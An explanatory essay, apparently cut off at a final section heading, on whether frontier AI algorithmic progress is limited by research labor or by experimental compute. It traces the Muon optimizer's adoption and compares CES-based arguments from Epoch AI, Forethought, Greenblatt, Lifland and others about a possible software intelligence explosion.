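# Whether Frontier AI Progress Is Limited by Researcher Labor or by Experimental Compute

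## How AI research uses people and computing power

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. They improve these models partly by training them with more computing power and partly by finding better methods. Improvement in methods is called algorithmic progress, and it is measured by how much less training compute (the computing power used in a model's final training run) a lab needs to reach a given level of performance. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a lab with twice the chips and methods three times as efficient has six times the effective compute.

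Developing better AI methods takes both labor and computing power. Research labor is the thinking, coding and judgment supplied by people or AI agents. Experimental compute is the computing power used to test ideas, including in trial runs whose weights a lab never releases. Which of them limits progress has become a pressing question because AI agents now supply research labor in bulk. By mid-August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If labor is the limit, a growing supply of agents could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI accelerates AI progress by improving its own algorithms while the stock of chips stays fixed. If experiments are the limit, much of the new labor will be idle while it waits for chips.

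### The route of one idea into a frontier model

Muon is a convenient idea to trace because much of its history is public. It is an optimizer, a rule for adjusting a network's weights after each batch of training data. Most labs had long used one called AdamW. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) proposed a replacement that takes the running average of recent adjustments to each matrix of weights and evens it out, so that the matrix changes by a similar amount in every direction instead of mostly in a few. Evening out the average takes a few extra matrix multiplications per step.

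At this stage, developing the idea took mostly labor. According to the blogger varunneal, Muon grew out of a public contest to train a small GPT-style model as fast as possible. Its first tests were tiny, including one on a language model with 124 million parameters (adjustable weights). On their code page, Jordan and colleagues list a 1.35-fold improvement in the speed record for matching the smallest GPT-2, and a model as good as the largest GPT-2 trained with $175 of computing. A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which an innovation cuts the compute needed to match the old method's performance. Because the contest holds the hardware fixed, training time is a proxy for compute, so Muon's gain in that setting is roughly 1.35. When tests cost this little, chips hardly constrain researchers, who run short of ideas and the time to code them instead.

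Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, found that Muon needed a steady shrinking of the weights and a careful rescaling of the update to each parameter before it worked well on bigger models. With these changes, the lab measured a compute-equivalent gain of about two over AdamW. Comparing this with 1.35 proves little because the baselines differ, but some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of training compute, usually growing with it.

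A problem then arose in a mid-sized Muon run, where the attention logits shot past 1,000. These are the raw scores from which a model works out how much each piece of text should draw on the others, and very large ones can destabilize training. *论文专题讲解* (charles2530, 2025), a Chinese-language commentary on Moonshot's technical report, reproduces the curve. Moonshot's engineers wrote a correction that checks the largest score after every training step and, if it exceeds a preset threshold, scales down the weights that produced it (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K2*). With this correction, the Kimi Team trained a model of one trillion parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens (word fragments) with no spikes in the training error (Kimi Team, 2025, *Kimi K2*). That model has about 8,000 times as many parameters as the one in the early test. By June 2026, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash also used Muon, according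 to *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026).

Much of the labor on Muon came after the idea had proved itself. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success to a lucky fit between the optimizer and the lab's systems. Older versions of two standard software packages split data across chips in a way that suited Muon, but later versions stopped doing so. Moonshot's design also kept most weight matrices small, and its way of dividing work among chips distributed Muon's extra arithmetic with little communication. A lab with a different setup has to redo some of that engineering, and it may have to repeat the testing too. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW on models of 30 and 72 billion parameters, but that one type of layer trained better when the researchers switched it back to AdamW. Those runs took about 5 × 10²² arithmetic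 operations each, which is about a sixtieth of what Kimi K2 required by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token).

Nearly every step therefore requires labor. OpenAI's list of the steps in its own research includes designing an improvement, writing evaluations and infrastructure, catching bugs, and integrating the winning idea into a core training run. A failure at any of these can hold up the rest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) examines how much of such work AI now does. Anthropic divides the work into engineering (code, infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (deciding what to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next).

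Those decisions call for research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting their results. Taste matters most in deciding whether to test an idea at a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a list of over sixty tasks that make up AI research, divides such decisions into narrow tasks because people disagree about how much taste they require. Its example is deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an Anthropic researcher said that useful experiments go up to the people who decide on the big training runs, who want to reduce their uncertainty before they commit the compute. A short test can mislead them about the Muon optimizer, for example. In the simplified setting of *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer*, Muon usually makes fast early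 progress and then slows.

A frontier training run can take three months or more. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats slow processes as a separate drag on progress, alongside compute and tasks that are hard to automate. Adding researchers cannot speed up a run that has already started, and adding chips can shorten a run only if the work divides well among them. Even so, the Muon optimizer moved quickly from a blog post in late 2024 to a trillion-parameter model in July 2025.

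### Three uses for the same chips

The word "compute" causes confusion in this debate because labs use computing power for several purposes. Training compute produces the model that a lab will release. Experimental compute tests ideas. Research inference compute runs the AI agents that do research, and it became a serious expense more recently. Labs also use chips to serve customers, which is not part of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that writers most often mean training compute and sometimes experimental compute, while its own model instead concerns the conditions under which AI labor can replace human labor. Figures for "R&D compute" are also ambiguous, since some include final training runs and others don't.

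A chip performs a limited number of operations per second, so capacity used to run a coding agent is unavailable for training or testing models. Labs can move chips between jobs quickly, however. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra in one class of training workloads fell by 59.2 percent, and increased allocation to other models offset about 85 percent of that decline.

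AI agents that help with research run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. By arithmetic, the starting share must have been under one percent. Better software reduces this tradeoff by getting more agent labor from each chip. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in the capacity to run agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for the underlying computing capacity.

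The size of experiments matters as well as their number. A near-frontier experiment is a test run large enough, relative to the biggest current training runs, to show whether an idea works at their scale. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, calculate how many a lab can run by dividing its experimental compute by its training compute, then multiplying by a factor for how far small tests can substitute for large ones. A lab with equal experimental and training compute can run one full-sized test. If runs a thousandth of that size reliably predict the full-sized result, it can run a thousand of them instead.

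### What makes an input a bottleneck

An AI lab can be short of both computing power and good researchers, in the sense that more of either would speed up its progress. Calling one of them the bottleneck is a stronger claim, because it means that adding the other would achieve little without more of it. The question is therefore how much faster progress would go with ten times the labor and the same experimental compute, and how much faster with ten times the compute and the same labor. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers to estimate their progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

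Economists have a standard formula for such questions, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES function:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is experimental compute, L is research labor, and F is the combined research input they produce. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labor. The key parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, like cooks and stoves. Extra cooks help for a while, but a kitchen with one stove can make only a limited number of dinners. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), called the Cobb-Douglas case. Each addition of labor then raises F by less than the last, but F can grow without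 limit.

In this example, compute and labor both start at 1, representing today's levels, and have equal weights. Labor then rises to 10, a modest increase by the standards of this debate. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, although the chips running those agents would not be available for experiments.

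When σ = 0.5, ρ is −1. If labor grows tenfold and compute stays the same, the compute term is 0.5 × 1 and the labor term is 0.5 × 1/10. They add up to 0.55, and raising that to the power −1 gives about 1.8, so research input less than doubles. As labor goes to infinity, its term approaches zero and research input approaches 1/0.5, or 2. The table gives results for other values of σ, and its last two columns show the effect of doubling one input after the tenfold increase in labor.

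| σ | Research input with 10× labor | Ceiling with unlimited labor | Gain from then doubling labor | Gain from then doubling compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 5% | 83% |
| 0.7 | 2.4× | about 5× | 18% | 62% |
| 1 | 3.2× | none | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 4.3× | none | 73% | 21% |

In the top row, compute has become a binding limit, and additional labor has almost no value. At the lab's starting point, where both inputs equal 1, a one percent increase in either raises research input by about half a percent, whatever the value of σ. σ matters only as the inputs drift out of balance. A lab in 2026 could therefore find chips and people equally scarce and still not know how it would fare with ten times the labor.

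Increasing research input may not speed up progress by the same factor. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the rate of algorithmic improvement depends on research input, F, raised to a power λ. This power is at most 1, and it falls below 1 when researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. If λ were 0.5, the 3.2-fold increase in F in the third row would speed up progress only 1.8-fold. A second term allows for ideas becoming harder or easier to find as methods improve.

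The same gap separates claims about uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise researchers' output. Uplift can be large in coding, smaller in research labor as a whole, and smaller still in overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* gives estimates of 1.6 for engineering speed and only 1.15 to 1.2 for overall AI progress, since engineering is one part of research labor, labor is one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are one source of progress. A note from METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, gives a guess that overall uplift would reach 2 once researcher uplift reached about 3.5. The formula, with equal weights, σ at 1 and no penalty for parallel work, gives 1.9 for the same researcher uplift.

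The formula may be unreliable for changes this large. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that economists often estimate σ from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, so even the tenfold example is well outside the observed range. It also objects that such estimates are based on adding workers, not on making them smarter or faster. For AI research in particular, estimates based on labs' spending differ on whether σ is above or below 1.

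## The case that experimental compute sets the pace

The case for a low σ starts from the limited guidance that theory gives machine learning researchers. They find out what works mainly by running experiments, which takes chips. Forethought summarizes the argument fairly, though it ultimately rejects it. A lab can make better use of its chips for a while, but past some point, having more AI researchers to code up experiments no longer helps. Progress then slows, because the easiest discoveries come first and each later one takes more testing.

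The case rests on several premises, some firmer than others. One is that ideas are plentiful but few work. Suppose a lab has enough compute to run 100 tests a month, and 2 percent of its ideas are good. If nobody can tell in advance which ones are good, the lab will find about two improvements a month, whether its researchers propose 1,000 ideas or 100,000.

Ideas aren't plentiful everywhere, though. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap gains at first, but their progress roughly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. METR estimated that human labor cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed, and returns to that spending diminished much less. Tests on such a small model cost little, so the agents were probably limited more by a lack of good ideas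 than by a lack of chips.

The argument also assumes that researchers will remain bad at predicting which ideas will work. If 10 percent of the ideas they chose in the example worked, the lab would find ten improvements a month on the same chips. If all of them worked, it would find 100, a fiftyfold gain from labor alone. Muon's history supports this assumption, since the runaway attention scores appeared in a mid-sized run after small tests had gone well. Whitfill and Wu give the opposing view that carefully selecting and designing experiments can substitute for running more of them.

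Good researchers can also get more tests out of each chip by catching bugs before launch and stopping hopeless runs early, but these savings are limited. A lab that wastes half its experimental compute can at most double its useful tests by eliminating the waste.

If the premises hold, the conclusion follows from the equation that Whitfill and Wu use for algorithmic progress:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

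A is algorithmic efficiency, F is research input and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. When σ is below 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, adding AI researchers can raise F only up to a ceiling. Explosive progress then requires φ above 1, so that each advance makes the next proportional advance easier. But if φ were above 1, a fixed group of human researchers would also eventually produce explosive progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

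### Borrowing from other industries

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make this argument in economic terms in their Epoch AI essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Their larger claim is that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs. The obvious possible exception is a software intelligence explosion, or "software-only singularity". Epoch AI had earlier judged one about as likely as not, on the assumption that researcher effort is the only input. Erdil and Barnett think this assumption is probably false. In their view, research needs experimental data as well as thinking, and if the two are complements, any acceleration ends when the lab needs more chips.

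How soon it ends depends on σ. They knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they looked at other parts of the economy, where complementarity is common. Their example is US manufacturing, for which the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between labor and capital in 2014. At that value, they write, a software-only singularity would "fizzle out" before efficiency had improved tenfold.

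Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's reply, quotes this passage and says he isn't sure where the tenfold figure comes from. In his own reconstruction, the limit applies to the speed of progress, not the total amount. With unlimited AI researchers and today's chips, algorithms could improve about six times as fast as they do now (five times, without his rounding).

Whitfill and Wu's equation offers one way to get from 0.7 to Epoch AI's figure, if the AI workforce grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Let r, the return to research, be the number of times efficiency doubles when research input doubles. With equal weights and σ at 0.7, 1 percent more labor raises research input by 0.5 percent at first, but by only 0.33 percent once the workforce has grown fivefold. Progress accelerates only while r times this percentage is greater than 1. It therefore never accelerates if r is below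 2. If r is 3, acceleration stops after a fivefold improvement in efficiency, which fits Epoch AI's claim.

An r of 3 is on the high side. Even odds that a loop driven only by researcher effort would accelerate imply an r of around 1, and Cunningham and colleagues also use 1 in a rough calibration. At that value, the estimate of σ borrowed from manufacturing hardly matters, because once experiments count for half of research input, the loop is too weak to accelerate even if σ is 1. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore depends as much on the weight given to compute as on how easily labor can replace it.

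Epoch AI also has some evidence from software. Among the software fields it compared, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each at three- to fourfold a year. This match suggests that compute may set the pace, but Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, so growing labor could explain much of the progress too. Erdil and Barnett add that software libraries and AI coding tools have automated much of the programming in research without causing an explosion of discoveries. They acknowledge that this is evidence about how coding combines with other research tasks, and only indirectly about how research effort combines with experiments. They call their evidence low in quality and don't rule out a σ of 1 or more in AI research, but they still consider a software-only singularity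 unlikely by default.

A factory may be a poor guide to an AI lab. Forethought points out that a washing-machine factory would gain much less than a lab from optimizing every part of its operation, and that it has no clear equivalent of testing an idea at small scale first. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones suggests that this is because extra workers at first have too few machines, but firms later reorganize production to suit the labor they have. Fast AI researchers might do this in a lab within weeks.

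Small errors in σ also greatly change the ceiling on the speed of progress. The economic estimates Davidson had heard of run from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, the ceiling is 5 times today's speed at 0.7, 32 times at 0.83, about 100 times at 0.87 and over 1,000 times at 0.91, so an estimate borrowed from economics would have to be very accurate to settle much. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and on a list of things unlimited labor could do, such as designing much better experiments. This is also a judgment, and he grants that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling.

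### Tests that grow with the frontier

The compute argument has a weakness that is easy to miss in the comparison with factories. Chips matter to research because they run experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. A lab that doubles its algorithmic efficiency can train twice as many test models of a given ability on the same chips. In a software intelligence explosion, labor and the number of experiments would then both grow, so research would no longer have the fixed input that was supposed to stop the explosion.

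The near-frontier version of the argument closes this gap. In this version, progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which depends on Whitfill and Wu's ratio of research compute to training compute. Better algorithms don't change this ratio, because a method that doubles what a test run achieves also doubles what the frontier run achieves. A test of the same relative size therefore still takes the same share of the lab's chips.

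The need for compute also rises as labs scale up. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect. Suppose a lab can run ten full-sized tests today, its research compute grows as fast as the world's stock of chips, and its training runs grow 4.5-fold a year. In five years it could run only two. If its research compute and training runs both stayed at today's size, it could still run ten, however much its software improved.

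Forethought objects that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years, and it didn't. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute in that time, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell sharply.

That is a serious problem for the near-frontier view, though there are ways around it. A leading lab might have kept its own ratio steady by taking a growing share of the world's chips. Researchers might also have become better at predicting large runs from small ones. Whitfill and Wu's formula has a multiplier for this skill, but they hold it constant, in effect assuming that AI systems extrapolate no better than people do. If better researchers can raise the multiplier, labor can replace compute. Their test of the near-frontier view against four labs' spending can't settle this, because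 it also holds the multiplier constant.

Some historical evidence supports the need to test at scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports on a literature review and small-scale tests by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab. The team found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers couldn't just scale them up from smaller versions.

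However, the methods labs found may partly reflect what they were looking for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs developed methods suited to large scales because they were scaling up. A lab that expected its supply of chips to stay fixed would have more reason to look for methods that make the most of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues also think it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises with training compute. Direct comparisons between small and large runs are better evidence of this than the record of what labs chose to build.

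### Forecasting from compute alone

If experiments really do set the pace, a forecast of compute is enough to forecast AI progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a model on this basis. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with 50 percent reliability. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Their model has two equations:

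Y = G(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. The function G converts effective compute into a time horizon. The equation for algorithmic progress includes experimental compute, E, but not labor. In that equation, λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find.

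Dividing that equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β. The rate can be steady only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, so efficiency ends up growing at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that experimental and training compute both grow in step with total R&D compute, which in their usage includes final training runs. This gives their main result:

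growth of Y = k × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Here k is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1 percent more training compute. More compute raises the time horizon by allowing bigger training runs (the 1 in the brackets) and better algorithms (λ/β). If k and λ/β stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI agents then reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, instead of 2029 on the earlier trend. At 80 percent reliability, they reach it seven years later than on that trend. More demanding milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens during the slow period. The delays also lengthen if returns to training compute diminish, in which case a one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability arrives seven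 years late instead of two.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models whose members differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. Within each family, the time horizon rose roughly as a power of training compute over a ten-thousandfold range, with some leveling off at the top. This supports a constant k but doesn't test whether experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress, and they note that other models with a constant k would fit equally well.

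They left labor out because they found it plausible that compute is the main bottleneck and wanted to keep the mathematics simple. They acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity by assumption. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes nearly the opposite simplification, modeling how AI labor replaces human labor and setting experimental bottlenecks aside, so neither model can show which input limits progress.

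In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labor back to their model, with an elasticity of substitution between labor and compute (σ) of 1 and a weight of about two-thirds on labor. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50, so including labor seems to change the result little. They also expect growth in labor and compute to slow together, since the same investment pays for both.

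But the 45 percent figure assumes that OpenAI's staff grows only 1.6-fold a year, as it had in the past. With the same parameter values, a tenfold increase in research labor would lengthen the time horizon about as much as a threefold increase in both training and experimental compute. An increase in labor that large is now plausible. By August 2026, OpenAI's agents were already working about three workdays for every human workday. Even if an agent's workday is worth much less than a person's, past hiring is a poor guide to how fast research labor can grow.

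## The case that research labor sets the pace

A lab that multiplies its research labor can learn more from the experiments it already runs, as well as queue up extra ones. In his Forethought essay, Tom Davidson writes that researchers could think of better algorithms, design more informative tests, run them at smaller scale, stop them once the result is clear, and speed up every layer of the software. Each of these gets more progress from the same chips, so labor partly replaces compute.

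In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) guess how much such savings are worth. They imagine a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company can use 5 percent of its compute to run 30 copies for every human researcher, while people still choose the experiments.

Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute much of the gain to less waiting. Suppose the best team in a lab normally gets 20 percent of the chips. Giving it all of them would speed it up only about 1.5-fold today, because the chips would sit mostly idle while the team wrote code for its next run. If the coding took almost no time, the team could go about five times as fast. They estimate that being able to shift chips this way would speed up algorithmic progress 1.5- to 3-fold overall. Smaller experiments and less waste would each contribute another factor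 of 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments 1.1 to 1.5. Multiplying these factors, with a deduction for blind spots that identical AIs would share, gives 5.8, and they settle on 5.

These factors may overlap, since a lab that has shrunk a test saves less by stopping it early. The method also fails when they extend it to an AI that chooses the experiments too. The factors then multiply to 417, which they reject as too high. They use 25 instead, a figure based mostly on surveys.

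Davidson's main objection is to the CES formula's assumption, when σ is low, that the scarcest input limits research. He thinks a lab has several routes to better AI and needs only one that isn't short of compute. It might extrapolate from small runs, build better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), or have models produce training data for their successors. With abundant labor, the lab would shift toward whichever route needed the least compute.

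Some AI progress takes insight but very little compute. For example, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a November 2024 entry in the public contest to train a small GPT-style model cut training time from 7.8 to 7.2 minutes by using a pattern of connections from a 2015 computer-vision network. However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from a few scale-dependent innovations, whose value small tests could miss.

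Davidson's forecast is more cautious than his list might suggest. He gives a software intelligence explosion a 10 to 40 percent chance despite compute bottlenecks. His definition is demanding, since it requires effective compute to grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He isn't sure that he and Epoch AI disagree about the outcome.

His favored range for σ, 0.83 to 1, also allows an explosion to get well under way before a shortage of chips stops it. With equal weights on labor and compute, 100 times the labor raises research input 6-fold at the bottom of the range and 10-fold at the top. With 100,000 times the labor, it rises 20-fold at the bottom and more than 300-fold at the top.

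### The argument from history

In a comment on Forethought's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt challenged the use of a low σ. He estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in the 13 years since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. The number of people working on frontier AI had grown only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two inputs were poor substitutes, such uneven growth should have made one of them almost worthless.

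The CES formula shows how severe this problem is. Suppose that σ is 0.7, that labor has grown about 3,000-fold since AlexNet, and that a 1 percent increase in either input helps equally today. In 2012, 1 percent more labor would have raised research input by only about 0.01 percent. If the inputs were instead in balance in 2012, extra compute would add almost nothing today. With a σ this low, labor and compute can both matter only for a short period, which would have to be now. The problem is much milder if σ is 0.83, because 1 percent more labor in 2012 would still have added 0.11 percent.

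Greenblatt makes the same point by imagining a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks at a tenth the speed of a typical lab employee. If Bob assumed that his labor and compute were in balance, he would calculate from the formula that billions of superintelligent colleagues could make progress only a few times faster, even though real labs already outpace him by far more than that.

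Davidson replied that Bob would have more chips than he could use, so he would have no reason to assume balance. Labs today pay high salaries for top researchers, and those researchers ask for more compute, so both inputs have value. This reply answers the Bob example but does not explain the coincidence. Davidson accepted that the historical argument counts against the simple formula, and he leaned further toward a σ above 0.83 as a result.

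Davidson thought the argument was much weaker against the near-frontier version, since the number of near-frontier experiments hasn't grown by orders of magnitude. He guessed that research labor had grown about a hundredfold in a decade, or only tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and lower average quality. At a σ of 0.7, a tenfold increase from an even balance between labor and compute would cut the effect of an extra 1 percent of labor on research output from 0.5 percent to 0.27 percent. Extra labor would have become less valuable but still worth hiring. The near-frontier version can therefore explain the past decade without relying on a coincidence or assuming that labor can replace compute.

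Greenblatt challenges the view that compute sets the pace with a thought experiment about a company that has OpenAI's resources but is staffed by aliens. They think a tenth as fast as people, and their best researcher is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Greenblatt guesses that this company might progress a tenth as fast as OpenAI. By symmetry, a company whose staff thought ten times as fast as people, and were all as good as the best human researchers, should progress perhaps ten times as fast as OpenAI. It would be surprising if the returns to better labor happened to run out at the level of OpenAI's current staff.

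A defender of the near-frontier version can answer that the aliens have plenty of compute and lack only labor. This would mean that more chips would be useless to them, which Davidson doubts because they could still use chips to search automatically through model designs or to run every test at full size. He calls the alien example probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, though not a fatal one.

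Greenblatt also sketches a version of the compute argument that his objections don't rule out. In it, more compute always helps, but labor multiplies progress only up to a cap that hardly depends on the number of chips. This could be true if a lab with enough staff always did best to spend extra compute on bigger tests without adding people. It would mean that labor eventually becomes worthless if both inputs keep growing together. Greenblatt finds this a bit wild, but Davidson does not. The history of the field doesn't rule out such a cap, and neither has direct evidence of where it would be.

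### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare three imaginary companies. NormalCorp is a future frontier lab. AutomatedCorp is the same lab after 200,000 AI researchers, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, have taken over its research. For them, a year with 10 million chips is like 50 years with 200,000 chips. SlowCorp differs from NormalCorp by a similar amount in the opposite direction. All three have the same total compute, measured in years of work by an H100, a common Nvidia AI chip.

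| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a frontier lab | Like today's labs after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chip-years | About 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

If compute alone set the pace, SlowCorp would achieve as much in its week as NormalCorp does in its year. Greenblatt and Lifland find this hard to believe, because SlowCorp's 800 ordinary researchers would have only a week to plan, code and interpret a year's worth of experiments. They guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total in a tenth of its year or less. If so, they argue, AutomatedCorp should beat NormalCorp by a similar factor, which they put at 10 or more, with a best guess of 20. Someone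 who expects SlowCorp to nearly keep up with NormalCorp should expect automation to add little.

This reasoning assumes that losing labor and gaining it have symmetric effects. Greenblatt and Lifland try to make the two steps comparable by assuming that large teams duplicate more work. On their assumptions, the fivefold cut in SlowCorp's staff and the fiftyfold increase in AutomatedCorp's each change effective labor by a factor of about three. Combined with the change in available time, this reduces SlowCorp's labor about 150-fold and increases AutomatedCorp's by about the same factor.

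In the CES formula, balanced at NormalCorp and ignoring differences in skill, AutomatedCorp outperforms NormalCorp by the same factor as NormalCorp outperforms SlowCorp only when σ is 1. That factor is then twelve. When σ is 0.7, SlowCorp achieves only about a fortieth as much as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp achieves just four times as much. As σ falls, SlowCorp does worse and AutomatedCorp gains less, so someone who believes σ is low can agree that SlowCorp would do terribly and still expect little from AutomatedCorp.

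Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate this objection and compare it to growing wheat. A farmer who loses 99 percent of the water loses most of the crop, but having a hundred times as much water hardly helps. They doubt AI labs are in the same position. Compute has already varied by more than seven orders of magnitude without either input becoming useless, and labs can't buy much faster or much better employees at any price, so they can't reach an ideal balance by hiring. The SlowCorp argument therefore relies on the argument from history, and the near-frontier version weakens both arguments.

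In a reply to Greenblatt and Lifland, a reader points out another asymmetry. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and can't finish a normal large training run in a week. If AI research had developed under those conditions, engineers would have built training runs that finish in a day and automated much of the routine testing. Some of SlowCorp's trouble comes from using methods designed for a different balance of people and chips. AutomatedCorp would inherit unsuitable methods too, but its researchers would have decades of thinking time to replace them. Correcting for this makes SlowCorp look less hopeless, which weakens the case for a large gain from automation. When the reader tried to picture a SlowCorp adapted to its circumstances, the intuition behind that case disappeared.

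### Research taste as a multiplier

Most of these arguments concern the amount of labor, but its quality may matter more. Even if chips limit how many tests a lab can run, better choices of experiments can raise the value of each one, which is why *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* calls research taste a multiplier on compute efficiency. In the earlier example, perfect selection gave the lab a fiftyfold gain.

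The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) incorporates this distinction between quantity and quality. Faster coding helps less as experimental compute runs short, while better taste keeps increasing the value of each experiment. The fastest scenarios usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI capability quicker than the last. In 26 percent of simulations with Lifland's parameters, AI takes less than a year to go from fully automating coding to far surpassing the best humans at virtually every mental task. However, many of the parameters are intuitive guesses, including several about how quickly AI taste improves.

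The limited evidence on human research taste suggests that it varies widely. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research at their company would go if everyone were as good as the best employee rather than the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast, including a factor of 3.25 from choosing better experiments.

That comparison overstates what a real lab would gain, because it already has its best people, and they may set the direction for everyone else. Removing them could slow the lab more than copying them would speed it up. Kokotajlo and Lifland partly allow for this by assuming that moving from today's mixture to all-best staff captures half the gain, or a factor of 2.5. The SlowCorp comparison has the same weakness, since SlowCorp loses every above-median researcher.

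In *You can't skip exploration*, Oliver Sourbut (2025) divides research output into three factors: how many experiments researchers run, how much they learn from each, and how well they choose them. Choosing well takes careful planning and also taste, which researchers acquire by doing experiments in a particular field. Sourbut compares taste to capital that loses value as the field moves on, which in AI can happen very quickly. Even a very fast and knowledgeable AI would need to run experiments before it could choose them well.

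On this account, research taste makes compute more productive, but researchers need compute to develop it. Cutting off a brilliant team's experiments would slow its work now and weaken its judgment later. The team can improve its taste without more chips if it learns more from each experiment, and AI researchers may be good at this. In the discussion below Forethought's essay, Davidson supposes that it takes 1,000 experiments to move the frontier one step. A human expert might see ten of them, while AI copies that share what they learn could draw on all 1,000. Human colleagues also learn from one another, so the real advantage would be smaller than a hundredfold.

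However, buying large amounts of AI labor doesn't guarantee good research taste. The agents in METR's (2026) NanoGPT experiment were probably short of good ideas, and a lab with millions of similar agents might still lack the kind of labor that can replace compute.

### When better algorithms improve both inputs

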